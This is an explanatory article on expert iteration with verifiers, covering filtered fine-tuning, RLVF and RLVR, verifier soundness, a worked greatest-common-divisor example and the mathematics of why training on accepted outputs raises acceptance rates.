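# Expert iteration with verifiers: training a model on its own accepted outputs

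## What is expert iteration with a verifier?

Expert iteration trains a machine-learning model in repeated rounds. In each round, a search procedure or plain repeated sampling finds outputs better than the model usually gives, and the model then trains to imitate them. A verifier is a program that takes an input and an output and accepts or rejects the output. With a verifier, each round consists of sampling many outputs from the model, keeping those the verifier accepts, and training the model on them. The next round starts from the updated model. Nobody has to supply worked examples. The method suits tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as with many problems in mathematics and programming.

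### Policy, sampling and fine-tuning

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A policy assigns each input a probability distribution over outputs. From here on, we use the example of a policy that reads two whole numbers and writes their greatest common divisor and a short proof. The example comes from *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024), which describes training a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on numbers up to 10,000.

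Such a network writes its output one token at a time. A token is usually a word or a piece of a word, but here it is a plus or minus sign, a digit, or a marker for the end of a number. Lecture slides from MIT on the same work describe how the network assigns a probability to every possible next token and the program draws one at random, repeating until it draws a special end token. This procedure is called *sampling*. Two samples for the same input can differ, and the probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In the encoding that Amit and colleagues chose, the answer "53, with coefficients 1 and −1" takes nine tokens. If the policy gave each of them a probability of 0.9, it would produce the full answer only about 39% of the time.

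*Supervised fine-tuning* adjusts the network's parameters to make a given target output more probable for a given input, in practice by raising the sum of the log probabilities of the target's tokens. The procedure is the same whether a person, another program or the policy itself produced the target. Supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own accepted outputs is called *filtered fine-tuning*, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

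### A verifier for the greatest common divisor

For the input (212, 159), the policy outputs a divisor d and two integers, z1 and z2. The verifier checks that d divides both 212 and 159, and that 212·z1 + 159·z2 = d.

| Output | Does d divide both numbers? | 212·z1 + 159·z2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 with (1, −1) | yes | 212 − 159 = 53 | accept |
| 53 with (−2, 3) | yes | −424 + 477 = 53 | accept |
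| 53 with (1, 1) | yes | 212 + 159 = 371 | reject |
| 106 with (2, −2) | no, 159 leaves a remainder | 424 − 318 = 106 | reject |
| 1 with (1, −1) | yes | 212 − 159 = 53 | reject |

Together, the two checks show that a positive d is the greatest common divisor. If d divides both numbers, it cannot exceed their greatest common divisor. The equation shows that d is a sum of multiples of 212 and 159. The greatest common divisor divides any such sum, so a positive d cannot be smaller than it. The verifier also needs to check that d is positive, because otherwise −53 with (−1, 1) would pass. The policy can produce such an answer because it writes a sign in front of every integer.

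The same answer can have many valid proofs. Since 212·3 and 159·4 both equal 636, adding 3 to z1 and subtracting 4 from z2 leaves the sum unchanged. The reverse step also works and leads from (1, −1) to (−2, 3). In the third row of the table, 53 is the right divisor, but the verifier rejects the whole output because the proof fails, so getting an output accepted is harder here than getting the divisor right.

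The *acceptance rate* p(x) is the probability that the verifier accepts one output sampled from the policy for the input x. If the policy produced 53 with (1, −1) in 20% of its samples on this input, 53 with (−2, 3) in 5%, and no other valid proof, p(x) would be 0.25. Averaging p(x) over all the inputs the policy may face gives an overall acceptance rate p, which Amit and colleagues call the model's Verifiability.

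An *honest demonstration* is an accepted output from a trusted source other than the policy. For the divisor task, that source can be the extended Euclidean algorithm, which uses repeated division and keeps track of the coefficients. It divides 212 by 159 and gets remainder 53, finds that 53 divides 159 exactly, and returns 53 with (1, −1). The verifier also accepts (−2, 3), but the algorithm would never return that pair. Because the algorithm produces honest demonstrations efficiently, one can train the same model on either these demonstrations or its own accepted outputs and compare the results. Many practical tasks have an efficient checker but no efficient program for producing honest demonstrations.

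### Completeness and soundness

When the verifier alone decides which outputs enter the training data, the method depends on how reliable its verdicts are. Amit and colleagues take their standard from *interactive proofs*, a theory from the 1980s about how a weak but trusted verifier can check the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover. The prover states an answer, the verifier may ask it questions over several rounds, and the verifier then accepts or rejects the answer. In its simplest form, where each input has one correct answer, the theory has two requirements.

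*Completeness*: there is an honest prover which, for every input, gets the correct answer accepted with probability 1.

*Soundness*: for every input and every wrong answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whoever argues for it.

The number s is the soundness error. "Whoever" includes a prover with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code. The verifier must also be efficient and use less computation than the honest prover; otherwise it could compute the answer without the proof. The divisor verifier meets all of these requirements with s = 0. It needs two multiplications, an addition and two divisions with remainder. The proof is a single message, which *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares to a proof in a book that the reader checks without exchanging messages with its author.

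A weaker verifier gives a simple example of a nonzero s. Suppose it checks the equation and the sign of d, then tests whether d divides just one of the two input numbers, chosen by a fair coin toss. The output 106 with (2, −2) satisfies the equation, and 106 divides 212 but not the other number, so this verifier accepts a wrong answer half the time. It accepts no wrong answer more often than that, because a wrong positive d that satisfies the equation must fail to divide at least one of the two numbers. Its soundness error is therefore one half. Requiring d to pass seven independent random tests would reduce the error to 1 in 128, although checking both numbers is simpler.

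Soundness turns an acceptance rate into a statement about correctness. Let the policy's acceptance rate be β. Every accepted output is either correct or wrong, so

β = P(accepted and correct) + P(accepted and wrong).

The first term cannot exceed the probability that the policy's answer is correct. The second cannot exceed s, since the verifier accepts any given wrong answer with probability at most s. Hence P(correct) ≥ β − s. With β = 0.9 and s = 0.01, the policy is right at least 89% of the time, and we can establish this without a list of right answers. For the divisor verifier, the bound is β itself. The bound is loose when s is large. Only wrong outputs can cause a false acceptance, which gives the sharper bound P(correct) ≥ (β − s)/(1 − s). For the coin-tossing verifier at β = 0.9, the sharper bound is 80%, while the simple one is 40%. A low acceptance rate does not imply that the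 policy is usually wrong. A policy that always wrote 53 with (1, 1) would always be correct on this input but have an acceptance rate of zero.

Another difference is that the acceptance rate is an average over inputs, while soundness holds for each input separately. A policy with β = 0.9 may still fail on the input a user cares about. But if the verifier accepts an answer, the user has grounds to trust it, however poor the policy is on other inputs. If the verifier rejects the answer, the user can sample again.

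### From tree search to sampling and checking

The term "expert iteration" predates its use with language models. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced it for the board game Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. The method extends imitation learning, where an *apprentice* network learns to copy the moves of an *expert*. Many problems have no expert worth copying, so the method builds a better one in every round. In Hex, the expert was a tree search, which simulates thousands of continuations from a position and concentrates on those that go well. The apprentice played games against itself to generate positions, the search chose a move for each, and the network was trained to predict those choices. The new network then guided the next search towards promising moves.

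That last step greatly strengthened the search, which won 97% of its games against the same search without a trained network to guide it. The final program started from the rules alone and won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in the same year without any human games, followed the same scheme. Anthony and colleagues describe it as developed independently and trained with roughly 100,000 times as much computation.

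*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) performed expert iteration without a search tree. With language models, the search became simpler still. The policy generates many complete outputs, and a checker accepts or rejects each one. The expert is the policy with its rejected outputs thrown away. Anthony and colleagues valued tree search partly because it can find strong moves far from anything the apprentice would have played, whereas sampling can only return outputs that the policy already produces at least occasionally.

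Filtering outputs and imitating those that pass was an established method for training language models by 2022, when STaR, the "self-taught reasoner", used known answers to select which of a model's own written-out solutions it should train on. The interactive-proof version followed in a May 2024 preprint, in which Amit and colleagues defined two training methods. Transcript Learning imitates honest demonstrations, which are recorded exchanges with the verifier. Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) uses no demonstrations and updates the policy only on its own accepted outputs. The group presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 under the title *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

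Between those two dates, a closely related method became far better known. Lambert and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tulu 3* in November 2024. The policy receives a fixed reward when a checker finds its output correct and nothing otherwise, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant approach to the later training stages of large reasoning models. In the current version of their paper, Amit and colleagues list RLVR under subsequent work on their own method and write that it "implements RLVF" with the drift penalty added.

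That description is mathematically fair, because when the reward is 1 and the penalty is zero, the expected reward is the acceptance rate, which RLVF maximises. It is much less secure as an account of where RLVR came from. Lambert and colleagues present their method as a simplified form of earlier work in which language models bootstrap their own reasoning. They name STaR and a 2023 method called TRICE, but do not cite Amit and colleagues. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) likewise traces RLVR to *Tulu 3* and to another 2024 language-model project, DeepSeekMath. STaR also predates the RLVF preprint by two years. Amit and colleagues added two things to filter-and-imitate training, a verifier with a proven soundness error and a definition of what a model trained against it can guarantee.

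Checkers also differ in whether they need a stored answer. Half of the 29,946 training prompts in *Tulu 3* were mathematics questions, for which a program compared the model's final answer with a stored one. The other half asked for outputs that met explicit constraints, which a program can test directly. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) still defines RLVR by a match with a known answer. Such a checker works only on questions that somebody has already answered. The divisor verifier needs no stored answer, so it works as well on a new pair of numbers as on the training data. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws the same distinction between the work of Amit and colleagues, in which a fixed, hand-written verifier continues to check each answer once the model is in use, and most earlier machine learning research on provers and verifiers,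 in which the verifier was used mainly for training.

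## What happens in one round of training?

A round starts with the current policy, a supply of inputs and the verifier, and ends with an updated policy. The common form has seven steps.

1. Draw a set of inputs.
2. Sample k outputs from the policy for each input.
3. Run the verifier on every output.
4. Discard the outputs that the verifier rejects.
5. Remove duplicates, so that no output appears twice for the same input.
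6. Cap the number of outputs kept for any one input.
7. Train the policy on what remains, and go back to step 1.

For the divisor task, step 1 is easy because a program can draw pairs of whole numbers at random. For other tasks, choosing inputs takes more thought. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find test inputs on which two candidate programs behave differently. For its reinforcement-learning phase, they picked 10,000 tasks, favouring those on which earlier samples had rarely succeeded. Steps 5 and 6 are optional. They keep easy inputs, which produce far more accepted outputs than hard ones, from filling most of the training set.

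### Which tokens the policy trains on

Each training example contains both the input and the output, but training raises the log probabilities of only the output's tokens. In the encoding that Amit and colleagues use, the pair (212, 159) takes seven tokens and its answer takes nine, so only those nine are trained on. The model still receives the input's tokens, since the answer depends on them.

The same applies to longer exchanges. If the verifier asks questions before it decides, the record contains both its questions and the policy's answers, but the policy trains only on the answers. The verifier picks its questions by a fixed rule that changes to the policy's parameters cannot affect, so training on the questions would only make the policy better at predicting them.

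Ma and colleagues apply the rule to a model that runs code over several turns and reads the results. They mask the initial prompt and everything the code environment returns, and train on the model's actions and final program. The roughly 60,000 successful records used in this phase came from a larger teacher model, but the masking works the same way when a model imitates its own accepted outputs.

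### The batch version and the online version

In the batch version, the policy stays fixed while a program collects a large set D of accepted outputs. Fine-tuning then runs to completion, usually with several passes over the data. It maximises

Σ over (x, y) in D of Σₛ log π(yₛ | x, y₁ … yₛ₋₁),

where π is the policy's probability for the next token and yₛ is the s-th token of the output y.

RLVF is the online version. It draws one input, samples one output and runs the verifier. If the verifier accepts, the parameters θ change at once:

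θ ← θ + λ · Σₛ ∇ log π(yₛ | x, y₁ … yₛ₋₁).

∇ is the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises the log probability fastest, and the learning rate λ sets the step size. If the verifier rejects the output, θ does not change. The resulting policy receives the next input. After N inputs, the algorithm returns the average of all the parameter settings it passed through, which is standard in the theory of such methods.

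| | Batch version | Online version (RLVF) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that generates the outputs | the same one for the whole round | the latest one |
| When the parameters change | after all the sampling | after each accepted output |
| Use of an accepted output | several passes | one update |
| Repeated outputs | usually removed | each repeat counts again |

The batch version is easier to run because generation and training can use separate software and machines, and a person can read the data before the model trains on it. However, after the first parameter update, the remaining examples come from an earlier version of the model. The online version always trains on outputs from the current model (on-policy data), and on average its update follows the gradient of the acceptance rate, but each update has to wait for new outputs.

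Many systems fall somewhere between the two. Even Amit and colleagues did not update after every acceptance in their own experiment. In each iteration, they sampled one proof for each of 2,048 inputs, ran the verifier on all the proofs and then updated the parameters. The policy had already trained on honest demonstrations, which had raised its acceptance rate to 40% or 48% (the paper gives both figures), so even the first batches contained about 800 to 1,000 accepted outputs.

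### Why rejected outputs need no backward pass

A neural network computes its token probabilities in a *forward pass*, which carries numbers from the first layer to the last. Sampling takes one forward pass per token. An update also needs a *backward pass*, which goes back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the log probability of the output. A backward pass takes more computation than a forward pass.

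In RLVF, the gradient is multiplied by 1 if the verifier accepts the output and by 0 if it rejects it. The program can therefore generate the whole output, run the verifier, and do the backward pass only if the output is accepted. At an acceptance rate of 5%, this skips 19 out of 20 backward passes. The batch version skips the same passes by deleting rejected outputs before fine-tuning starts. Rejected outputs still have to be generated and checked, which takes most of the compute in a round when few outputs pass.

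Not every method that learns from a verifier makes this saving. Many reinforcement-learning systems sample a group of outputs for one input and compare each reward with the group's average. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) includes one such variant, which subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. If the verifier accepts one output in a group of eight, that output gets a weight of about 2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. Training then makes the accepted output more likely and the rejected ones less likely, so all eight need a backward pass.

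### One round on the divisor task

In an invented example, a round draws 1,000 pairs of numbers and samples 8 outputs for each pair, giving 8,000 outputs. The verifier accepts 5% of them, or 400.

If every pair had the same 5% chance, the probability that all eight samples fail would be 0.95⁸, or about 66%. About 663 pairs would then produce no accepted outputs, and the other 337 would supply all 400. But some pairs are harder than others. For (212, 106), the policy only has to write 106 with the coefficients (0, 1). Two unrelated numbers near 10,000 may need coefficients in the thousands, and one wrong digit makes the proof invalid. Suppose instead that 100 of the pairs are easy, with an acceptance rate of 41%, and 900 are hard, with a rate of 1%. The average is still 5%.

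| | 100 easy pairs | 900 hard pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs sampled | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Outputs accepted | 328 | 72 | 400 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 188 | 71 | 259 |
| Left after a cap of 2 per pair | 166 | 71 | 237 |
| Pairs that contribute an example | 98 | 70 | 168 |
| Pairs that contribute none | 2 | 830 | 832 |

The number of accepted outputs is the same as before, but they come from half as many pairs. The policy trains on 237 examples, about 3% of what it generated, and 832 of the 1,000 pairs contribute no training examples.

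The easy pairs make up a tenth of the inputs but supply 82% of the accepted outputs. Removing duplicates and applying the cap lowers their share to 70%, and a cap of one output per pair would lower it to 58%. RLVF neither removes duplicates nor caps outputs, so it would perform 400 updates on these outputs, 328 of them on easy pairs.

### Published counts from a larger run

Few groups publish what each round produced. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports these results for a model that writes formal specifications of programs. A specification states which inputs a program may receive and which outputs are correct for them. The model writes specifications in Lean, a programming language whose compiler can check mathematical proofs. The model also learns to write the programs and to repair rejected specifications and programs. Training started from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight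 model with 27 billion parameters.

To be accepted, an output must compile, pass a fixed set of tests and then satisfy several other language models that act as judges. Because of the judges, this verifier has no proven soundness error, unlike the divisor verifier.

Sampling also differs from the plain loop. The policy produces one *chain* of attempts per problem and task, rather than k independent outputs. It writes an output, receives the compiler errors and the judges' objections, and tries again, up to 8 times in the first two rounds and up to 16 in the last.

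| Round | Chains | Accepted chains | Share accepted | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode problems | 5,239 | 2,268 | 43% | 3,610 |
| Codeforces problems | 3,778 | 1,248 | 33% | 2,137 |
| Last round | 3,208 | 1,444 | 45% | 521 |
| Later scan of all records | – | – | – | 384 |
| Total | 12,225 | 4,960 | 41% | 6,652 |

LeetCode and Codeforces are websites with programming problems. Unlike the divisor example, the first two rounds produced more training samples than accepted chains, presumably because a chain that needed repairs can be used more than once. It can supply examples of repair, and Wang and colleagues also rewrote such chains into single examples whose reasoning covers the first attempt, the feedback and the correction. The last round produced only 521 samples from 1,444 accepted chains because it also ran on problems reserved for a later reinforcement-learning phase,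 and those problems added nothing to the fine-tuning data.

Most samples came from repairing failed attempts. In the LeetCode round, 685 chains (13% of those started) passed at the first attempt, and feedback raised the share that passed to 43%. Only 1,112 of the 6,652 samples from the three rounds and the scan were plain first attempts.

These rounds loosely follow the standard loop. The first two sampled from the same policy, which had been fine-tuned on LeetCode data. Only the last sampled from a policy trained on the results of the first two. The policy's own outputs make up only a third of the final 19,492 training samples. The rest came from a pipeline where larger models wrote the specifications and programs.

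Performance improved as the data grew. Wang and colleagues measured pass@4, the share of test problems on which at least one of four sampled outputs is accepted. For writing specifications, pass@4 was 30.7% after training on the LeetCode data alone and 39.3% after adding the first round of expert iteration. Adding the remaining data raised it to 47.3%. The first comparison better isolates the effect of expert iteration, because the set of problems grew only from 2,687 to 2,733, while the second step mixed two more rounds with new problems and more output from the larger models. For writing programs, pass@4 rose from 38.0% to 52.0% and then fell to 48.7%, a drop of ten problems in a test set of 300, which could be chance.

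Han and colleagues describe a final stage of training that is closer to the plain loop. Their language model has 105 million parameters and starts from random noise, refining all positions of the output together instead of writing token by token. It takes 16 steps for speed or 64 for accuracy. After a reinforcement-learning phase, they sampled the model in each round on a pool of 50,000 problems without answers, kept the outputs the verifier accepted and fine-tuned the model on them. One task was Countdown, where the model must combine four or five given integers by arithmetic to reach a target. As with the divisor, the verifier needs no stored answer.

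On Countdown, four rounds raised accuracy from 24.3% to 45.6% in the quick mode, which uses 16 steps, but only from 50.5% to 51.4% in the slow mode, which uses 64. Training mostly brought the quick mode nearly up to the level of the slow one, much as the Hex network learned to reproduce moves that a slower tree search had found. On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, five rounds raised accuracy from 68.8% to 93.8% in the quick mode and from 79.8% to 99.1% in the slow mode.

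### Samples per input and temperature

With k samples, an input with acceptance rate p(x) contributes at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − p(x))ᵏ. For the hard pairs above, where p(x) is 1%, that probability is 7.7% with eight samples and 47% with 64. Drawing more samples per input therefore brings harder inputs into the training set.

Extra samples per input also use computation that could go to new inputs. With a budget of 64,000 samples, a designer could draw 64 outputs for each of 1,000 pairs or 8 outputs for each of 8,000 pairs. If a tenth of the pairs in both cases are easy, the first plan produces at least one accepted output for about 527 pairs, of which 81% are hard, and the second does so for about 1,344 pairs, of which 41% are hard. Both plans yield about 3,200 accepted outputs in total. A large k makes most sense when inputs are scarce or the hard ones matter most. For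 the divisor task, where inputs are free, a small k is reasonable, and Amit and colleagues used k = 1.

Real inputs can vary widely in difficulty, as they did in the later reinforcement-learning phase that Wang and colleagues ran with 16 outputs per problem. Over the whole phase, about a quarter of the 27B model's attempts at specifications passed every check, counting repairs. If all problems had been equally hard, roughly 1% of the groups of 16 would have contained no success, but 37% of them contained none.

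*Temperature*, written T, controls how varied the samples are. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For example, if three possible tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these become about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05 at T = 0.7, and 0.91, 0.09 and 0.002 at T = 0.3.

A low temperature (T) avoids random slips, which matters when a single wrong digit makes a proof fail. But it also makes the samples repetitive, and if the correct token is the second most likely one, lowering T makes it rarer. A high temperature makes the samples more varied, but more of them are rejected. Wang and colleagues sampled at 0.7 for expert iteration and at 0.3 for evaluation, where variety matters less. They present these values as settings, not as the result of a comparison. RLVF as defined samples from the model's unmodified probabilities, which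 corresponds to T = 1. At any other temperature, the outputs come from a slightly different distribution than the one the update adjusts.

### Duplicates and the cap per input

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues (2023) emphasized variety in a method they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. For each question in a set of school mathematics problems, they sampled 100 solutions, kept the correct ones, and removed all but one of those that used the same list of equations. Models improved more when the training data contained more distinct solution paths. With paths pooled from several models, LLaMA-7B reached 49.3% on the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 35.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on human-written solutions.

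Comparing equations makes sense for written solutions because two texts can differ in every sentence and still contain the same reasoning. For the divisor task, comparing outputs token by token is enough. The task also has less variety to preserve. Every valid proof for (212, 159) differs from (1, −1) by a multiple of (3, −4), so a second proof adds little to what the policy learns from the first. It may even hurt training, since the policy then divides its probability between two targets when either would do. This favors a cap of one or two on short proofs and a higher cap where different solutions teach different methods.

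Wang and colleagues removed duplicates and kept at most three samples per problem and task. These steps removed only 57 duplicates and 11 samples above the limit, since one chain per problem and task leaves little to remove. With 100 independent samples per question, the same steps would determine much of what the training set contains.

### Where each round starts and what it keeps

Fine-tuning can begin from the previous round's policy or from the original base model. Continuing from the previous policy takes less compute, because the model trains only on the new data, and it is the natural choice for the online version. However, damage can accumulate across rounds. If a policy trains too long on a small, lopsided first batch, the damage carries into the second round and narrows the range of outputs the policy samples. Restarting from the base model removes that damage and leaves the accepted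 outputs as the only thing that passes from one round to the next. Wang and colleagues restarted each time and trained for three passes over the data. ReST-EM, a method from 2023, also restarts.

A restart does not preserve abilities outside the task. After fine-tuning, the 27B model's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 84.1% to 31.0%. Reinforcement learning later raised it to 69.3%.

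When training restarts, the designer almost has to keep the old data, because the new policy would otherwise lose whatever only the earlier rounds had found. Wang and colleagues kept the data from every round. If the verifier is sound, accepted outputs stay correct, so a divisor proof accepted in round 1 is still valid in round 5. Keeping old data also protects against bad luck, because a hard pair that yielded one proof in round 1 may yield none in round 2. The argument for dropping old data is that a weaker policy produced it. Early accepted outputs may be clumsy or needlessly long, and if they outnumber the recent ones, the new policy will imitate them. RLVF goes furthest in dropping old data, using each accepted output only once.

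How many rounds are worth running depends on what is left to learn. *OptProver* (2026) describes a model that writes formal proofs. On the OptBench benchmark, the first round of training brought by far the largest gain, both for a single attempt and for the best of 32, and each later round added less. The paper attributes this to the first round dealing with the easy and moderate problems, which leaves hard ones whose long proofs allow little room for error. Similarly, in the divisor example, once the policy reliably solves the 100 easy pairs, more outputs on them change little. Further progress has to come from the 900 hard pairs, only 70 of which produced any accepted outputs in the first round.

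## Why does imitating accepted outputs raise the acceptance rate?

A round of training uses only outputs that the policy could already produce, but it changes how often the policy produces them. In the earlier example for (212, 159), the policy wrote 53 with (1, −1) in 20% of its samples, 53 with (−2, 3) in 5%, and something invalid in the other 75%. The verifier removes the invalid outputs, so 80% of the training examples for this input use (1, −1) and 20% use (−2, 3). If the policy learned to copy those proportions exactly, the verifier would accept everything it wrote for this input.

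### From filtering to a guarantee

Let V(x, y) be 1 if the verifier accepts output y for input x, and 0 if it rejects it. Assume for now that the verdict involves no chance, as with the divisor verifier. Accepted outputs then follow the distribution

π⁺(y | x) = π(y | x) · V(x, y) / p(x).

Multiplying by V removes the rejected outputs, and dividing by p(x) makes the remaining probabilities sum to 1. The formula applies only when p(x) is above 0, since an input with no accepted outputs adds nothing to the training data.

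Fine-tuning raises the average log probability that the new policy, π_new, gives to these outputs. This is the same as making π_new resemble π⁺, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(π⁺‖π_new) = Σ π⁺(y | x) · log [π⁺(y | x) / π_new(y | x)],

where the sum runs over all outputs y. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Expanding the logarithm gives a term that depends only on π⁺, which training cannot change, minus the average log probability that fine-tuning maximises. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes training on positive examples in the same way, as a cross-entropy loss between the filtered distribution and the policy.

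An exact fit has a divergence of zero and an acceptance rate of 1. Real training never fits exactly, but we can find a minimum acceptance rate for an imperfect fit using the *data-processing inequality*: if we put samples from two distributions through the same procedure, the divergence between the resulting distributions is no larger than the divergence between the originals.

Let the procedure be the verifier, which replaces each output with its verdict. Samples from π⁺ always become "accept". Samples from π_new become "accept" with probability p_new(x), the new acceptance rate. The divergence between these two distributions of verdicts is 1 · log(1/p_new(x)), so

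−log p_new(x) ≤ KL(π⁺‖π_new), and hence p_new(x) ≥ exp(−KL(π⁺‖π_new)).

Before training, π_new is still π, and the ratio π⁺/π equals 1/p(x) for every accepted output. The divergence therefore starts at log(1/p(x)), where the bound equals the initial acceptance rate, p(x). Any training that lowers the divergence for an input below this value must raise its acceptance rate. With p(x) = 0.25, the divergence starts at about 1.39. If training lowers it to 0.5, the acceptance rate is at least 60%, and at 0.1 it is at least 90%.

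The true rate can be much higher than the bound. A policy that always wrote 53 with (1, −1) would have an acceptance rate of 1, but its divergence from π⁺ would be infinite because it never writes the other valid proof. We can see where the gap comes from by splitting the divergence into two parts:

KL(π⁺‖π_new) = −log p_new(x) + KL(π⁺‖π_new⁺).

Here π_new⁺ is the new policy's distribution over accepted outputs. The second part measures only how much the relative proportions of valid proofs differ between the new and old policies. This difference does not affect the acceptance rate.

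The guarantee applies to the full distribution π⁺, but the network is trained on a finite sample from it. A network that memorises the few proofs in its training set can lower its training loss without getting much closer to π⁺. The inequality also doesn't cover inputs outside the training set. Improvement on new pairs of numbers depends on the network learning something general about divisors from the pairs it was trained on.

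Statisticians call this two-step scheme *expectation-maximisation*, a method for fitting models with hidden variables. Here the observed event is the verifier's acceptance, and the hidden variable is the output that led to it. The expectation step computes π⁺, the distribution of outputs given acceptance, and the maximisation step fits the policy to π⁺. *BRiTE* (2025) connects STaR and similar methods to a variant in which filtered samples replace the exact expectation step.

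### When the verdict depends on chance

If the verifier accepts some outputs at random, even a model that exactly fits the accepted outputs can fall short of full acceptance. Qin and Springenberg (2025) show this in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* with a choice between two levers, where one always gives a reward and the other gives one half the time. The coin-tossing divisor verifier gives the same numbers. Suppose a policy writes 53 with (1, −1) half the time and the wrong answer 106 with (2, −2) the other half. The verifier always accepts the first and accepts the second half the time, so the acceptance rate is 75%.

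After filtering, correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by two to one. A policy that copies this mixture is right two thirds of the time and has an acceptance rate of 5/6, or about 83%. Training longer on the same data does not raise the rate further, since the policy already fits that data perfectly, but training on newly sampled and filtered outputs does. If the policy fits the filtered data exactly in each round, the odds of a correct output double every time, and the acceptance rate rises to 90% after the second round and 94% after the third.

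### The gradient of the acceptance rate

RLVF updates the policy after each accepted output, so its analysis starts from a single step. The acceptance rate for one input is

p(x) = Σ π(y | x) · V(x, y).

The verdict V does not depend on the policy's parameters, so only π contributes to the gradient. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, we get

∇p(x) = E[V(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)],

where the expectation E is over outputs sampled from the current policy. Averaged over inputs, this is Lemma 4.3 of Amit and colleagues. Their version also covers exchanges in which the verifier asks questions. The probability of such an exchange includes a factor for each question, but those factors do not depend on the policy's parameters and drop out of the gradient.

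The quantity inside the expectation, multiplied by the learning rate, is the RLVF update. RLVF is therefore a form of REINFORCE, the classical policy-gradient method, which multiplies the gradient of an output's log probability by the reward. In RLVF the reward is 1 or 0, with nothing subtracted from it. Any single step may still lower the acceptance rate, because the update from one sampled output is a noisy estimate of the average update.

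Dividing the equation by p(x) gives the gradient averaged over accepted outputs only, which equals ∇log p(x). *RL2ML* (2026) uses this to estimate ∇log p(x) from successful samples. This gradient is also the direction of the first fine-tuning step in a batch round. So for a single input, the batch and online versions start in the same direction and diverge once the batch policy has moved away from the policy that generated its data.

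Qin and Springenberg describe what happens after that first step. For any positive number r, r ≥ 1 + log r. Setting r = π_new/π shows that

p_new(x) ≥ E[V(x, y) · (1 + log π_new(y | x) − log π(y | x))],

with outputs sampled from the old policy. The only part of the right-hand side that training can change is the log probability of accepted outputs, which is what filtered fine-tuning maximises. Filtered fine-tuning on all accepted outputs therefore maximises a lower bound on the average acceptance rate. The bound becomes looser as the policy changes. At p(x) = 0.25, an exact fit has an acceptance rate of 1, but this bound guarantees only about 60%. The exponential bound is tighter for a single input, while this one adds up neatly over many inputs.

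To fix this, Qin and Springenberg weight each accepted output by the ratio of its probability under a recent copy of the policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. If the recent copy were the current policy, the old batch would give an unbiased estimate of the current ∇p(x). In the lever example, this leads to the best choice without new samples. The weights can become extreme for long outputs, so they limit them.

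They tested the method on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with 1,000 curated reasoning traces. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same traces, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, from 60.6% to 64.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and only from 94.4% to 94.8% on MATH500. This is weak evidence about expert iteration, because another model had written the traces and the weights relied on a stand-in for that model's probabilities. The AIME gain is also only three problems out of 30.

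### Which inputs get the most training?

So far, we have treated each input separately. A real policy shares parameters across inputs, and the number of accepted outputs kept for each input determines how much that input influences the shared parameters.

If we draw 100 samples each for an easy input with an acceptance rate of 0.9 and a hard one with a rate of 0.01, the verifier accepts, on average, 90 outputs for the easy input and one for the hard input. The easy input then supplies 90 of the 91 training examples if we keep every accepted output, but only half of the examples if we keep one per input.

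Pooling accepted outputs weights each input's ∇log p(x) by its acceptance rate p(x). Since ∇log p(x) = ∇p(x)/p(x), the weighted gradient is ∇p(x), so pooled training follows the gradient of the sum of acceptance rates. Keeping the same number of accepted outputs per input follows the gradient of the sum of log p(x) instead, which multiplies the easy input's ∇p(x) by 1.1 and the hard input's by 100.

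A toy model shows how much this changes training. Each input has its own adjustable number u, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The last two columns of the table show how strongly each rule pushes u up.

| Rule | Factor on ∇p, easy input | Factor on ∇p, hard input | Push on u, easy input | Push on u, hard input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all accepted outputs | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Equal weight per input, unlimited samples | 1.1 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
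| Equal weight per input, 8 samples | 1.1 | 7.7 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GRPO, large groups | 3.3 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Pooling gives the easy input an update about nine times as large as the hard input's, while equal weighting with unlimited samples roughly reverses that ratio. With very small steps at a constant learning rate, raising the hard input's acceptance rate from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 19 times as long under pooling as under equal weighting.

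For a small step of a given length, pooling still gives the largest increase in the average acceptance rate. The sum of logarithms can increase even when that average falls. For example, if the hard input's acceptance rate rose from 0.01 to 0.05 while the easy input's fell from 0.9 to 0.3, the sum would increase, but the average would fall from 0.455 to 0.175. However, the easy input's rate can rise by at most 0.1, while the hard input's can rise by up to 0.99, so equal weighting makes more sense for a long run, provided the policy does not lose what it can already do.

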